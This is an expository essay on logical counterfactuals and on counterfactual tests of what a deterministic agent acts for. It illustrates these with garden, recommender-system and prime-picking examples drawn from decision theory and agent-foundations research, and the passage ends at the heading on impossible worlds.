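# Logical counterfactuals and tests of what a deterministic agent acts for

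## Goals, side effects and facts fixed by logic

When Alice waters her plants, they grow and her water bill goes up. She causes and expects both outcomes, but she waters for the sake of the growth, and the higher bill is a side effect. A common way to tell the two apart is a *counterfactual test*, under which an agent acts for an outcome if the agent would have acted differently had the action not led to it. Alice would not have watered the plants if watering did nothing for them, but she would still have watered them if it didn't raise her bill.

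The test is harder to apply when the agent is a computer program. A program's output on a given input follows from the program's text, much as "7 is prime" follows from the definition of a prime number. Asking what the program would have done otherwise can therefore mean asking what would be true if a mathematical fact were false. A claim about what would be true under such a supposition is called a *logical counterfactual*, or in philosophy a *counterpossible*. Researchers in decision theory and agent foundations (the part of AI safety research that uses idealised mathematical models of agents) have proposed several ways to make sense of these claims but have not settled on one.

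### What an agent acts for

Here, an outcome is a *goal* of an agent if the agent acts for its sake, and a *side effect* of an action if it plays no part in why the agent took the action. A goal can be a means to something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the plant-watering example and also describes a robot built to fetch coffee, which must acquire beans and operate an espresso machine on the way. Both steps are goals, because the robot would skip either one if that step were sure to happen anyway.

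The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the distinction between goals and side effects to Thomas Aquinas, who held that someone defending himself may kill his attacker while intending only to save his own life. In the stock modern example, a terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. The civilian deaths are a goal for the terror bomber, as a means to an end, and a side effect for the tactical bomber. This is true whether or not the tactical bomber's raid is easier to justify, the question most philosophers who discuss the example want to answer.

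Under the test Kamm (2025) gives in *Intention and Genocide*, an agent intended an outcome if its absence would have given her at least some reason to drop the act, or to switch to another act that did produce the outcome. Requiring only some reason matters when people have several reasons at once. Suppose Alice also likes being outdoors with a hose. She might go on watering even if it did nothing for the plants, and growth would still have been one of her goals.

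Kamm also shows that a person can act *because of* an outcome without acting *in order to* bring it about. Someone may decide to go on living because she will not be in pain, even though she does not go on living in order to be free of pain. Freedom from pain is then a condition of her choice, not a goal. By the definitions above, it is not a side effect either, because it is part of why she chooses as she does. So asking only whether she would have acted differently can pick out conditions as well as goals.

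Ward and colleagues want a version of the test for machine-learning systems. Attributing intentions to these systems is contentious, so researchers often say only that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing a goal. One of the formal definitions Ward and colleagues give refers only to how the system behaves when its circumstances change.

### What a program returns

A *policy* is the rule that maps each input of an agent to an action. A thermostat's policy might be to turn the heater on below 18 degrees and off otherwise. A *deterministic agent* is one whose program and input together fix its action. An agent that flips coins also fits this definition if we count the flips as part of its input. Ward and colleagues model every policy as a deterministic function and give a private random seed to any agent that randomises.

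A simple program receives a whole number and returns the smallest prime above it. Given 7, it checks 8, 9 and 10, which are not prime, and then returns 11. This result follows from the program's text, the rules of the programming language and arithmetic, so nobody has to run the program to establish it. A fact that follows from definitions and mathematics alone is called a *logically fixed fact*. The output of a longer program would be harder to work out, but it would be fixed in the same way.

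Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, draw the line with a video-game player called Alexei, who can hold an entire game in his head. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, which is an empirical matter. Once he knows which deterministic game it is, he has nothing left to be unsure of, because what each sequence of button presses leads to is a matter of logic. (Real players have limited heads and can be unsure of both.)

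"Had it rained on Tuesday" describes a way the world could have been, even though Tuesday was dry, whereas "had this program returned 10 when given 7" describes something impossible, because the program returns only primes and 10 is not prime.

Some suppositions similar to the second are unproblematic. A cosmic ray might flip a bit in the computer and put a 10 on the screen, or the programmer might have written a program that returns the next multiple of five. But in the first case the machine has failed to carry out the program, and in the second it is carrying out a different one, so neither is a case of *this* program returning 10 on 7. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that an agent choosing between actions should likewise consider alternatives by varying the logical output of its decision algorithm,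 not what the hardware physically emits. A deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment selects exactly one action, and they concede that the question of what "would happen" if it selected another looks ill-defined at first glance.

Some decision theorists nonetheless make the question part of their account of rational choice. In *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek treats a decision algorithm as a mathematical function that takes a situation and an option and returns an expected value. He then describes functional decision theory (FDT), according to which agents should consider what would happen if their algorithm output different choices.

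### Causal models and interventions

Causal models are a well-developed tool for handling ordinary counterfactuals. A *causal model* is a set of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, the field began in the statistics of the 1920s, and philosophers now apply such models to counterfactuals, decision theory and the analysis of causation.

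We can model Alice's garden with three variables, each either 0 or 1: whether she waters (W), whether the plants grow (G) and whether the bill goes up (B). In a dry week, the equations are G = W and B = W. Her policy determines W. We assume that growth is worth 10 to her and the higher bill is worth −1.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside the system and leaves the other equations as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that any suitable outside causal process counts, whether or not a human is involved. A frost that kills the plants sets G to 0, just as a gardener could. Intervening differs from observing. If Alice's husband sees that the bill is low, he can infer that she did not water. If the bill is low because the water company waived the charge, he can infer nothing from it about the watering.

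Here is what happens to Alice's choice under each intervention, provided she knows about it:

| Intervention | Worth to her if she waters | Worth to her if she does not | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | Waters |
| Plants never grow (G = 0) | −1 | 0 | Does not water |
| Plants grow regardless (G = 1) | 9 | 10 | Does not water |
| Bill never rises (B = 0) | 10 | 0 | Waters |
| Bill rises regardless (B = 1) | 9 | −1 | Waters |

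The counterfactual test can be carried out with interventions. A gardener waters her plants, which makes them grow and also adds to her water bill. Cutting the link between watering and growth, by whatever method, changes what she does, but cutting the link between watering and the bill does not.

An intervention can also replace a variable's equation when setting a fixed value would be too crude. Ward and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends videos and scores 1 whenever the user watches. The user prefers comedy or drama, with equal chance, and the program can tell which. He watches anything that matches his preference, as well as addictive content of either kind. The program therefore scores 1 every time, whether its policy is to always match his preference or to always serve addictive content. If the user's equation is replaced with that of a hypothetical person whom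 addictive content does not tempt, the matching policy still scores 1, but the addictive policy scores 0. The supposition is false of the actual user but coherent, since such a person could exist.

Intervening on the agent's own output is more problematic. In the standard method, as Soares and Fallenstein describe it, one cuts the action off from its causes, gives it a new value and works out the effects. The algebra works only because the intervention removes the equation that represented the program. If something else in the world depends on what the program computes, such as a second computer running the same program, the altered model has the two computers doing different things, which is logically impossible if both run the program correctly.

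### Proofs, conditionals and contradictions

The other approach is to reason about the program directly, as a mathematician would. A *formal proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. *Peano arithmetic* is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, covering zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction is the principle that if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it.

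Logicians can code programs and their runs as numbers, so Peano arithmetic has sentences about programs. Whenever a program halts with some output, Peano arithmetic proves that it does, in effect by writing out the run, and also proves that it returns nothing else. For example, it proves that the prime program returns 11 on input 7 and does not return 10.

One of the two methods that Soares and Fallenstein examine has an agent search for proofs of sentences of the form "if my program returns this action, then this outcome follows". What such a proof shows depends on what "if" means, and the word has more than one meaning in English. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with a familiar pair of sentences. Nearly everyone accepts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't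 killed Kennedy, someone else *would have*", which is the kind of conditional a counterfactual test needs, is true only if a second gunman was standing by.

Formal logic has a much weaker "if", called the *material conditional*. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. The prime program does not return 10 on 7, so "if the prime program returns 10 on 7, the moon is made of cheese" and "if the prime program returns 10 on 7, the moon is not made of cheese" are both true on this reading.

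Nor does it help to add the false supposition to the axioms and see what follows, because everything follows. The argument is short:

1. Suppose that the program returns 10 on 7.
2. Then at least one of these is true: the program returns 10 on 7, or 0 = 1.
3. But arithmetic proves that the program does not return 10 on 7.
4. So 0 = 1.

Any other sentence could have replaced "0 = 1", because every sentence follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this the *principle of explosion*. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, conditionals that hold for this sort of reason lead an agent to take a five-dollar bill when it could have taken a ten.

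Yet people often reason from logical impossibilities, and seem to do so sensibly. Soares and Fallenstein mention the open question of whether P = NP, which is roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P = NP, the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. That claim seems right, and it seems as if it would stay right even if someone proved that P and NP differ. But by explosion, it would then follow equally well that if P = NP, the cryptography would be fine. Soares and Fallenstein do not claim to know whether a satisfactory general method for handling such claims exists.

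### Does the test still work?

Suppose one program tends a simulated garden, and a second program computes the growth and the bill from the first program's output. It is then a logically fixed fact that watering raises the bill. If the counterfactual test uses a material conditional, "if watering did not raise the bill, the program would not water" is true simply because watering does raise the bill. The test therefore classifies the bill as a goal, along with everything else the second program computes from the watering. But "if watering did not raise the bill, the program would still water" is true for the same reason, which makes the bill a side effect. The test is useless because it gives both answers for every outcome.

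We can often run a counterfactual test without supposing anything impossible. If the program reads a description of the garden, we can give it a different description, in which watering is free, and see what it does. Its output on the new description is another fact about the program. But if we keep the input the same and suppose that the output was different, or that something which follows from the output by calculation alone was different, we are supposing something logically impossible. Can such a test still tell goals from side effects?

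This differs from the old dispute about free will, though the two are easy to confuse. If determinism is true, the state of the world in the distant past and the laws of nature together entail everything that happens later, including Alice's watering. Anyone who supposes that she stayed indoors must therefore also suppose that the past was a little different or that the laws failed somewhere. Philosophers disagree about which, but either way the supposition describes a coherent world, because it contradicts no definition or theorem. In the case of the prime program, a different past might have produced a different programmer, and different laws might make computers misbehave, but neither would make 10 a prime number.

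The difficulty also does not depend on the physical world being deterministic. Even if atoms decay at random and people have free will in the strongest sense, the prime program still returns 11 when given 7.

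## Counterfactual tests of what an agent acts for

Philosophers used counterfactual tests to try to understand *teleological* explanations before anyone wrote the tests as equations. A teleological explanation explains something by the end it serves, as in "Alice is watering so that the plants will grow." This explanation is puzzling because the growth comes after the watering and so can't have caused it.

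Charles Taylor, in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), and Larry Wright, writing in 1976, gave what Koons (1998) presents as a single definition. A behaviour B occurs for the sake of an outcome G if and only if

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because of that tendency.

Neither clause requires a later event to cause an earlier one, since watering tended to make plants grow long before Alice picked up a hose. Watering also tends to raise her water bill, so clause 1 is true of the bill as well, and clause 2 has to separate the goal from the side effect. If we read "because" counterfactually, clause 2 becomes the counterfactual test: B would not have occurred if it had not tended to bring about G.

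Clause 1 is too strict for agents who attempt the impossible. People have spent years trying to build perpetual motion machines, though nothing they did tended to produce one. Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* starts from the idea that a thinking system does what it *thinks* will bring about what it wants. Bennett builds on Taylor's theory but works with the agent's evidence. In his more exact version, an agent x pursues G when, for some kind of movement K, x gets sensory evidence that a K movement will get it G, and x makes a K movement.

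To exclude systems that are too simple, Bennett adds the condition that no single simple mechanism accounts for all of a system's goal-seeking. A thermostat set to 68 degrees fails this condition because one mechanical rule covers everything it does: its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. Bennett concludes that it is false to say the thermostat wants the room at 68. A hunting animal, however, runs, digs, climbs or keeps still in response to many sights, smells and sounds that have only one thing in common, which is that they are evidence about how to get food. He grants that each episode, taken separately, may have a deeper chemical explanation. So a deterministic agent can have goals in Bennett's sense, as long as it meets this condition.

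The thermostat fails the counterfactual test too, though for another reason. If someone disconnects the boiler, the thermostat still closes its switch at 66 degrees, even though this no longer warms anything.

### Two ways to break the link

Someone could tell Alice that watering is pointless because her plants might not grow even if she waters them, or because they might grow whether she waters them or not. *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that either remark contradicts the agent's intention. The two remarks give us two versions of the counterfactual test. In the *prevention* version, we check whether the agent would still act if the outcome could not happen, and in the *guarantee* version, we check whether it would still act if the outcome were certain.

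Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, in a 2018 paper on blameworthiness and intention, begin with a criterion that covers both. As Compagno quotes it, an agent intends an outcome of an action if he would not have acted had the action made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. Their formal definition uses the guarantee version and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which is the average worth of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In the restatement by Ward and colleagues, it works like this:

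1. Take the policy the agent follows and another policy it could have followed.
2. Choose a set of variables and work out their values under the first policy.
3. Suppose the agent follows the second policy, but hold those variables at the values from step 2.
4. If the second policy is now worth at least as much as the first, and holding fewer variables would not have been enough, the agent *intends to influence* each variable in the set.

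Ward and colleagues' first and simplest definition covers one action and one outcome. An agent intended outcome o of action a if some other action a′ would have been at least as good for the agent, had a′ been guaranteed to produce o too. With Alice's values from the last section (10 for growth, −1 for the higher bill), growth passes this test and the bill does not.

The guarantee and prevention versions agree for many agents. Suppose that acting is worth u to the agent, not acting is worth u′, and the outcome contributes v. If values add up, the guarantee version counts the outcome as a goal when u′ + v ≥ u, and the prevention version does so when u − v ≤ u′, which is the same inequality. (If the options tie, we count the agent as having no reason to act.) The versions can disagree only when one outcome affects how much another is worth.

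Ward and colleagues also prove that a modeller can rule out some outcomes as goals from the diagram of a causal model, in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. An outcome can be a goal only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to something the agent values. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He doesn't care about the car, so no arrow leads from it to anything he values, and its destruction can't have been his goal. An outcome can lie on such a path without being a goal, as Alice's water bill does because she dislikes paying it.

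### Two goals, either of which would be enough

Suppose Alice's enjoyment of being outdoors with a hose is worth 5 to her. Watering is now worth 10 + 5 − 1 = 14, and staying indoors is worth nothing. If the plants could not grow, watering would still be worth 4, so she would still water. If they were sure to grow anyway, staying indoors would be worth only 10, so she would still water. Growth therefore counts as a side effect under both versions. So does the enjoyment, since watering without it would be worth 9, and staying indoors with it would be worth only 5. Both versions therefore imply that Alice waters for no reason, although she has two good reasons to water.

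Ward and colleagues repair this by guaranteeing several outcomes at once. In their second definition, an outcome is a goal if it belongs to a set of outcomes that together pass the test and no smaller part of the set would pass. If Alice could have both the growth and the enjoyment indoors, staying in would be worth 15, which beats 14. Neither is enough alone, so both are goals. Adding the bill to the set lowers the total to 14, which still passes, but the bill is not a goal because the set passes without it.

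Ward and colleagues give the example of a charity donor who wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. None of these would be enough by itself to make her give. To illustrate, we can suppose that each benefit is worth 6 to her and the donation costs her 10, so donating is worth 8. If she were guaranteed one of the benefits whether or not she donated, keeping the money would be worth 6, and she would still donate. If she were guaranteed any two, keeping the money would be worth 12, and she would keep it. Each benefit therefore belongs to a smallest set of guarantees that would change her choice, in this case a pair, and so counts as a goal. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives but doesn't care about, belongs to no such set, so it isn't a goal.

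Small bonuses are harder to classify. Suppose a neighbour nods at Alice whenever she waters, and the nod is worth 1 to her. Watering is now worth 15, and so is staying indoors with the growth and the enjoyment guaranteed. The nod isn't needed to reach 15, so it is not a goal. But if the water company waives its charge, watering is worth 16, and staying indoors can match it only if the nod is guaranteed too. The nod has become a goal because the price of water fell, which is odd, since Alice's attitude to the nod has not changed. Kamm's test avoids this problem because it requires only that the nod's absence would have given Alice *some* reason not to water, which is true whatever the price of water.

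### Agents with a backup

Now suppose Alice turns on a tap that feeds a hose lying in the flower bed. A drip line on the same tap opens only if the soil stays dry. The hose works, the soil gets wet and the drip line never opens. Getting water from the hose into the soil was Alice's means of making the plants grow, so by the definitions used here it was one of her goals.

The prevention version classifies water from the hose reaching the soil as a side effect. If the hose were blocked, the drip line would open and the plants would grow anyway, so Alice would still turn on the tap. The guarantee version gives the right answer. If water from the hose were sure to reach the soil with the tap off, leaving it off would be worth 10, against 9 for turning it on. The versions disagree because the values are no longer additive. Water from the hose is worth a great deal if nothing else wets the soil,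 but nothing if the drip line does.

The guarantee version has trouble when two means are both necessary. Suppose the tap delivers water and dissolved fertiliser through separate pipes, and the plants need both. Guaranteeing the water alone does not make leaving the tap off any better, so the simple guarantee version classifies the water as a side effect, while the prevention version counts it as a goal. Ward and colleagues' second definition helps again, because guaranteeing the water and the fertiliser together is enough and neither can be left out.

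A backup can also be another action open to the agent. If the hose broke, Alice could carry rainwater to the plants in a watering can, which takes 3 in effort and leaves her with 7. The simple test still works here, since she would have acted differently had the hose not led to growth. But the formal definitions compare her action with an alternative, and the answer depends on which alternative we choose. She uses the hose for the sake of growth if the alternative is doing nothing, but not if it is using the can. The can makes the plants grow too, so guaranteeing their growth leaves the value of using it at 7. She prefers the hose to the can because it saves effort. Ward and colleagues handle this with a *reference set* of policies that the agent could have followed. For an outcome to be a goal, it has to pass the test against at least one of them.

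Finally, the backup may be another person, such as a neighbour who Alice knows will water the plants whenever she does not. The plants will then grow whatever Alice does. Ward and colleagues prove that under their definition an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would have been the same under every policy. By that definition, if Alice waters the plants anyway, she must be doing it for some reason other than to make them grow.

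### Outcomes that depend on chance

Agents often act without knowing how things will turn out. Ward and colleagues describe a robot surgeon whose patient will die without an operation and has a small chance of surviving with one. The surgeon operates and the patient dies. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the surgeon intends to influence whether the patient lives, but the definition doesn't distinguish trying to save the patient from trying to kill him.

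To separate the two, Ward and colleagues divide the possibilities into *settings*, each of which fixes everything left to chance, so that the policy determines what happens. If the operation has a one-in-ten chance of success, then in one setting in ten the patient lives if the surgeon operates and dies otherwise. Guaranteeing survival in that setting would make not operating just as good. In the other nine, the patient dies either way, so there is nothing to guarantee. The surgeon operated for the sake of survival in the one setting where it could be achieved, and death was not a goal in any setting.

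The full definition combines outcomes and settings. Let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative from the reference set, Y a set of variables and w the settings in which each variable is held fixed. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of Y in those settings if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with Y held in w at the values it has under π,

and if neither Y nor any of the sets of settings could be smaller.

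We can apply this to the video recommender from the last section, whose user watches anything that matches his preference or is addictive. Ward and colleagues add evenings when he falls asleep with the app running. Suppose that over ten evenings he wants comedy on four, wants drama on four and falls asleep on two. The app plays for one hour if he watches, three if he falls asleep and none if he turns it off, and the program scores a point for each hour. Its policy is to always show addictive content. The alternative is a perverse policy that shows drama when he wants comedy and comedy when he wants drama.

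| Policy | Comedy evenings | Drama evenings | Asleep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive content | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Perverse policy | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Perverse, with viewing guaranteed on comedy evenings | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Perverse, with viewing guaranteed on comedy and drama evenings | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |

The perverse policy catches up only when we guarantee an hour's viewing on all eight evenings when the user is awake, and it needs no guarantee on the two when he falls asleep. The program therefore acts for the sake of the viewing on the eight evenings and not for the three hours it gets on each of the other two, even though those two score the most.

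Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives the opposite answer. As Ward and colleagues restate it, an agent *intends to bring about* a particular value of a variable if it intends to influence the variable, the value is possible under its policy, and no other possible value is better for the agent. The best possible value here is three hours, so the program intends to bring about the three-hour evenings, which it has no control over, and does not intend the viewing it works to get. Ward and colleagues count both results as errors, which seems right.

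The result also depends on which alternatives are in the reference set. If the only other policy were to match the user's preference, that policy would score 14 without any guarantee. No outcome would then explain why the program chose addictive content over matching, so the program would have no goal under the definition. That is a reasonable answer to why the program chose one policy over the other, but not to what it is trying to achieve.

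### Actions that depend on what would have happened

*Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) doesn't require the agent to maximise anything. It starts from the difficulty of placing an intention in a causal model. People turn on a heater because of its effect on the room's temperature. If we add a variable for the intention, we need arrows from temperature to intention, from intention to heater, and from heater back to temperature. These arrows form a loop, which standard causal models do not allow. We could give each variable a time, so that an earlier temperature affects the heater later on, but Compagno and Zennaro want a method that also works on data that doesn't record times.

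They avoid the loop by making two copies of the model. One describes what would have happened if the agent had left things alone, and the other describes what did happen. An *intentional intervention* has three ingredients: the variable X that the agent sets, an effect Y of that variable, and a function f. The steps are these:

1. Copy every variable and its equation, and let both copies share the same background conditions, such as the weather.
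2. In the copy that describes what did happen, replace the equation for X with X = f(Y), where Y takes its value from the *other* copy.

The action now depends on one of its own effects, but only on the value that effect would have had without the agent. For example, a person might turn on the heater if the room would otherwise be cold. The background conditions have to stay roughly constant while the agent acts, or the room might warm up before the person reaches the switch.

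To find out which effect the agent acts for, an investigator changes the effects one at a time and sees whether the action changes. Compagno and Zennaro try this on a simulated smoker. Smoking (S) is 0 or 1, and it raises both pleasure (P) and tar deposits in the lungs (D):

- P = 1 + 0.5 × S + random noise
- D = 0.3 × S + random noise

In the copy without the agent, a fair coin decides S. The agent smokes if pleasure in that copy is above 1, and its rule does not use tar. By these equations, the agent smokes about 60 per cent of the time. When Compagno and Zennaro set tar to 0, the rate of smoking stayed the same. When they set pleasure to 0, the rate changed markedly, and the equations imply that the agent stops smoking. They conclude that the action depends on pleasure and not on tar.

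The simulation shows that the method can recover a dependence that the programmers put there. Whether the dependence amounts to a goal is less clear, because each simulated agent passes one of the two versions of the counterfactual test and fails the other. If we set pleasure to 2 instead of 0, the smoker gets plenty of it whether or not it smokes. Someone who smokes for pleasure would then have no reason to smoke, but the simulated smoker smokes all the time, because 2 is above 1. The paper's simulated heater user turns on the heater whenever the temperature would be below 0.5. It stops if warmth is guaranteed, but if we hold the room at 0, it keeps turning on a heater that does nothing.

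The method therefore identifies the effect that an action is sensitive to. This effect could be a goal, or it could be a condition of the kind Kamm describes, which an agent acts *because of* without acting *in order to* bring it about. To tell these apart, an investigator would have to look at how the action changes as well as whether it does.

An action may also have many effects that occur together. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno 2024) gives the example of sport, which makes people lose weight, which makes them fit and so helps them live longer. Sport also wins some of them medals. If we guess that people play sport to be fit, their real aim might be a later effect (a long life), an earlier one (losing weight), or one on a separate branch (medals). Compagno proposes interfering with the suspected effect, for instance by barring a random half of the athletes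 from competitions and seeing whether they train less. He treats a step along the way as a possible rival to the true aim, whereas here means count as goals too.

### Agents with false beliefs

Suppose Alice's husband has secretly replaced her plants with plastic ones, and she still waters them so that they will grow. Watering plastic does not tend to produce growth, so Taylor and Wright's first clause is false. Preventing the plants from growing changes nothing, because they weren't going to grow. If we look only at the world outside Alice's head, growth has no influence on what she does. Compagno accepts that his own method has this limit and gives the example of someone who performs magical rites to stay healthy. The rites have no effect on health, so an observer finds no evidence of the intention.

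Ward and colleagues deal with this by applying their main definition to the agent's *subjective* model, which represents the world as the agent believes it to be. In Alice's model the plants are real and growth depends on watering, so the calculation gives the same result as before, and growth is a goal.

They use a more violent example to show that false beliefs can cause the opposite mistake. Louis is driving to his uncle's house, intending to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In an accurate model, the pedestrian's death and the uncle's death are the same event, and Louis wanted it. If that death had been guaranteed anyway, staying in control of the car would have been just as good for him, so the test classifies the killing as intentional. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different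 people. Running over the pedestrian does nothing to the uncle, and the pedestrian's death has no value to Louis, so he did not act for the sake of either death.

The repaired definition requires us to know what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second, *behavioural* definition that uses the accurate model and does not mention the agent's utility. It requires us to know which policy the agent would adopt under each possible intervention on its environment. The agent behaviourally intends a set of outcomes if it would switch to a different policy once those outcomes were fixed at their actual values, and if no smaller set of outcomes, or smaller range of settings, would be enough to make it switch.

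They prove that the two definitions agree when the agent picks a policy with the highest expected utility under every intervention and switches to the alternative policy if there is a tie. Alice does not meet the first condition. If her husband swaps the plastic plants for real ones that grow without water, without telling her, she keeps watering. By the behavioural test, she has no goal, because the test depends on the agent noticing the change and adapting to it.

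Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true causal structure. This is harmless when the system is a heater and a room. For more complicated or disputed systems, they would drop the assumption and take account of what the agent knows, and they cite *Intents in Actions*, a 2025 paper by Meir Friedenberg and Joseph Halpern. Without such an addition, Compagno and Zennaro's method would also give the wrong answer about Alice's plastic plants.

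### What the tests vary

All of these tests change something about the link between an action and an outcome, but they do not all change the same thing.

| Test | What varies | What marks a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Wright, read counterfactually | Whether the behaviour tends to bring about the outcome | The behaviour would not occur |
| Bennett | The evidence about which movement will bring about the outcome | The agent makes whichever movement the evidence favours |
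| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, intention to influence | The values of variables under another policy | The other policy becomes at least as good |
| Ward and colleagues, subjective | The same, but only in chosen settings and in the agent's own model | The other policy becomes at least as good |
| Ward and colleagues, behavioural | Outcomes in the agent's actual environment | The agent changes its policy |
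| Compagno and Zennaro | The value that an effect would have had without the agent | The action changes |

We can compare two policies in a formal model only if the model allows the agent to follow either one. Ward and colleagues use models that contain an equation for every variable inside the system except the decision, so any policy can determine the decision. The modeller also chooses which policies go into the reference set. Compagno and Zennaro start with a model whose equation for the action describes what happens when no agent is involved. They then replace that equation with a function f that the modeller chooses.

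So the decision is free to take any value because the modeller either left out its equation or removed it. This is natural for Alice, since nobody knows the equation that predicts when she waters. For a deterministic program, we know the equation because it is the program's text. If the modeller includes it, the decision has exactly one possible value for each input, and every alternative policy describes a function that the program does not compute.

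## When the test supposes a logical impossibility

A programmer writes a short program to pick primes. It takes two numbers in order and, for each one, looks for a whole number from 2 to 5 that divides it. It returns the first number for which it finds no divisor, or 0 if both numbers have one. A user offers it 27 and 29. The program rejects 27 because 3 × 9 = 27, finds no divisor for 29 and returns 29. (Checking up to 5 is enough for numbers of this size, because a *composite* number, one that is a product of smaller numbers, always has a divisor above 1 that is no larger than its square root.)

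The number 29 is also a sum of two squares, 25 + 4, and 27 is not. But no step of the program deals with squares, so picking a sum of two squares is a side effect of its goal of picking a prime.

To get this result from the prevention version of the counterfactual test, we would ask whether the program would still have picked 29 if 29 had not been prime, and whether it would have done so if 29 had not been a sum of two squares. For the guarantee version, we would ask what it would have done if 27 had also been prime, or if 27 had also been a sum of two squares. All four suppositions contradict arithmetic, unlike the supposition that Alice's plants don't grow, which a frost could make true.

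### Three places where logic fixes the facts

A test can require us to suppose something impossible about the program's output, a mathematical consequence of that output, or a calculation inside the program.

When we ask what the program's choice achieved, we suppose a different output. Saying that the user got a prime because the program picked 29 suggests that she would not have got one if it had picked 27. But given 27 and 29, this program can only return 29.

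Functional decision theory depends on supposing logical impossibilities. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares an agent that follows the theory to a calculator. Working calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 wherever and whenever they are used, and the agent should likewise expect its decision function to always give the same output on the same input. Yet to consider an option it will not take, the agent has to imagine the function returning an output that it does not return.

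Such suppositions cause trouble even when the program is trivial and somebody else is doing the reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always returns "Low", in a setting that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". A second procedure tries to identify the best action by searching for a proof that some action leads to a payment of 3. If it considers "Med" before "High", it finds one. Arithmetic proves that the program does not return "Med", so anything at all follows from the supposition that it does, including a payment of 3. The procedure recommends "Med", which pays only 2. (An agent that proves things about its own action can make a similar mistake, as in the five-and-ten problem.)

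A second logical impossibility arises when we test mathematical consequences of the output. A program that returns 29 has also returned a prime, an odd number and a sum of two squares. To test whether its goal was to return a number with one of these properties, we have to suppose that 29 lacks that property.

The third place is inside the program, where the search for a divisor of 29 finds nothing. An investigator can use a debugger to force the search to report a divisor, and the program will then return 0. This is possible, but the machine is no longer carrying out the program correctly. The test shows that the output depends on the report, but not which property of 29 the report represents. If 27 and 29 are the only inputs we consider, "no divisor found" matches "is a sum of two squares" as well as it matches "is prime". If we suppose instead that the search found a divisor *and worked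 correctly*, we are again supposing that 29 is composite.

### An argument that every necessary property is a goal

Here is what happens when we apply the prevention version to the sum of two squares:

1. The program picked 29 for the sake of a property if it would not have picked 29 had 29 lacked that property.
2. It is logically impossible for 29 not to be a sum of two squares.
3. Every counterfactual with an impossible "if" part is true.
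4. So it is true that if 29 had not been a sum of two squares, the program would not have picked it.
5. So the program picked 29 because it wanted a sum of two squares.

The same argument works for every property that 29 has necessarily. It shows, for example, that the program picked 29 for being odd, even though the program rejected 27, which is also odd.

The third premise is the one that philosophers dispute. Berto and colleagues, in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, call those who accept it *vacuists*, and those who think some counterpossibles are true and others false *nonvacuists*. Vacuism follows from the standard theory of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been. Roughly, "if A had been the case, B would have been the case" is true if B holds in all the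 worlds that are most like ours among those where A holds. There is no possible world where 29 isn't a sum of two squares, so no world could make the counterfactual false.

Williamson defends this result in *Counterpossibles* by comparing it with the sentence "Every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs." Logicians count that sentence as true because there are no dolphins in Oxford, and they count "Every dolphin in Oxford lacks arms and legs" as true for the same reason. Both sound odd, and people are inclined to call the first one false, but logicians learned to overrule that inclination.

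If vacuism is right, it is also true that if 29 had not been a sum of two squares, the program would *still* have picked it, so the test also classifies the property as a side effect. The material conditional had the same problem, since it gave both answers for every outcome, and a conditional with "would" in it seemed to be the remedy. For a vacuist, that remedy works only when the supposition is possible.

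We might try to repair the test by changing the first premise so that a property counts as a goal only if "it would not have picked 29" is true and "it would still have picked 29" is false. But then no necessary property, including primality, can count as a goal.

No change of this kind can help, because the problem arises from an assumption weaker than vacuism. One of Williamson's arguments starts from the standard principle that the truth of a counterfactual depends only on which possible worlds make its "if" part true and which make its "then" part true. Neither "29 is not prime" nor "29 is not a sum of two squares" is true in any possible world, so we can swap one for the other in any counterfactual without changing whether it is true. A test that uses only the truth of such counterfactuals therefore has to treat the two properties alike, even if every counterpossible is false.

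Williamson gets from there to vacuism in one more step. "If A were the case, A would be the case" ought to be true whatever A is, so at least one counterfactual with an impossible "if" part is true. Since either all such counterfactuals are true or none are, they are all true. He also gives a shorter argument. If A could not be true without B, then B would be true if A were. An impossible A cannot be true at all, so it cannot be true without B, whatever B is.

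### Impossible worlds

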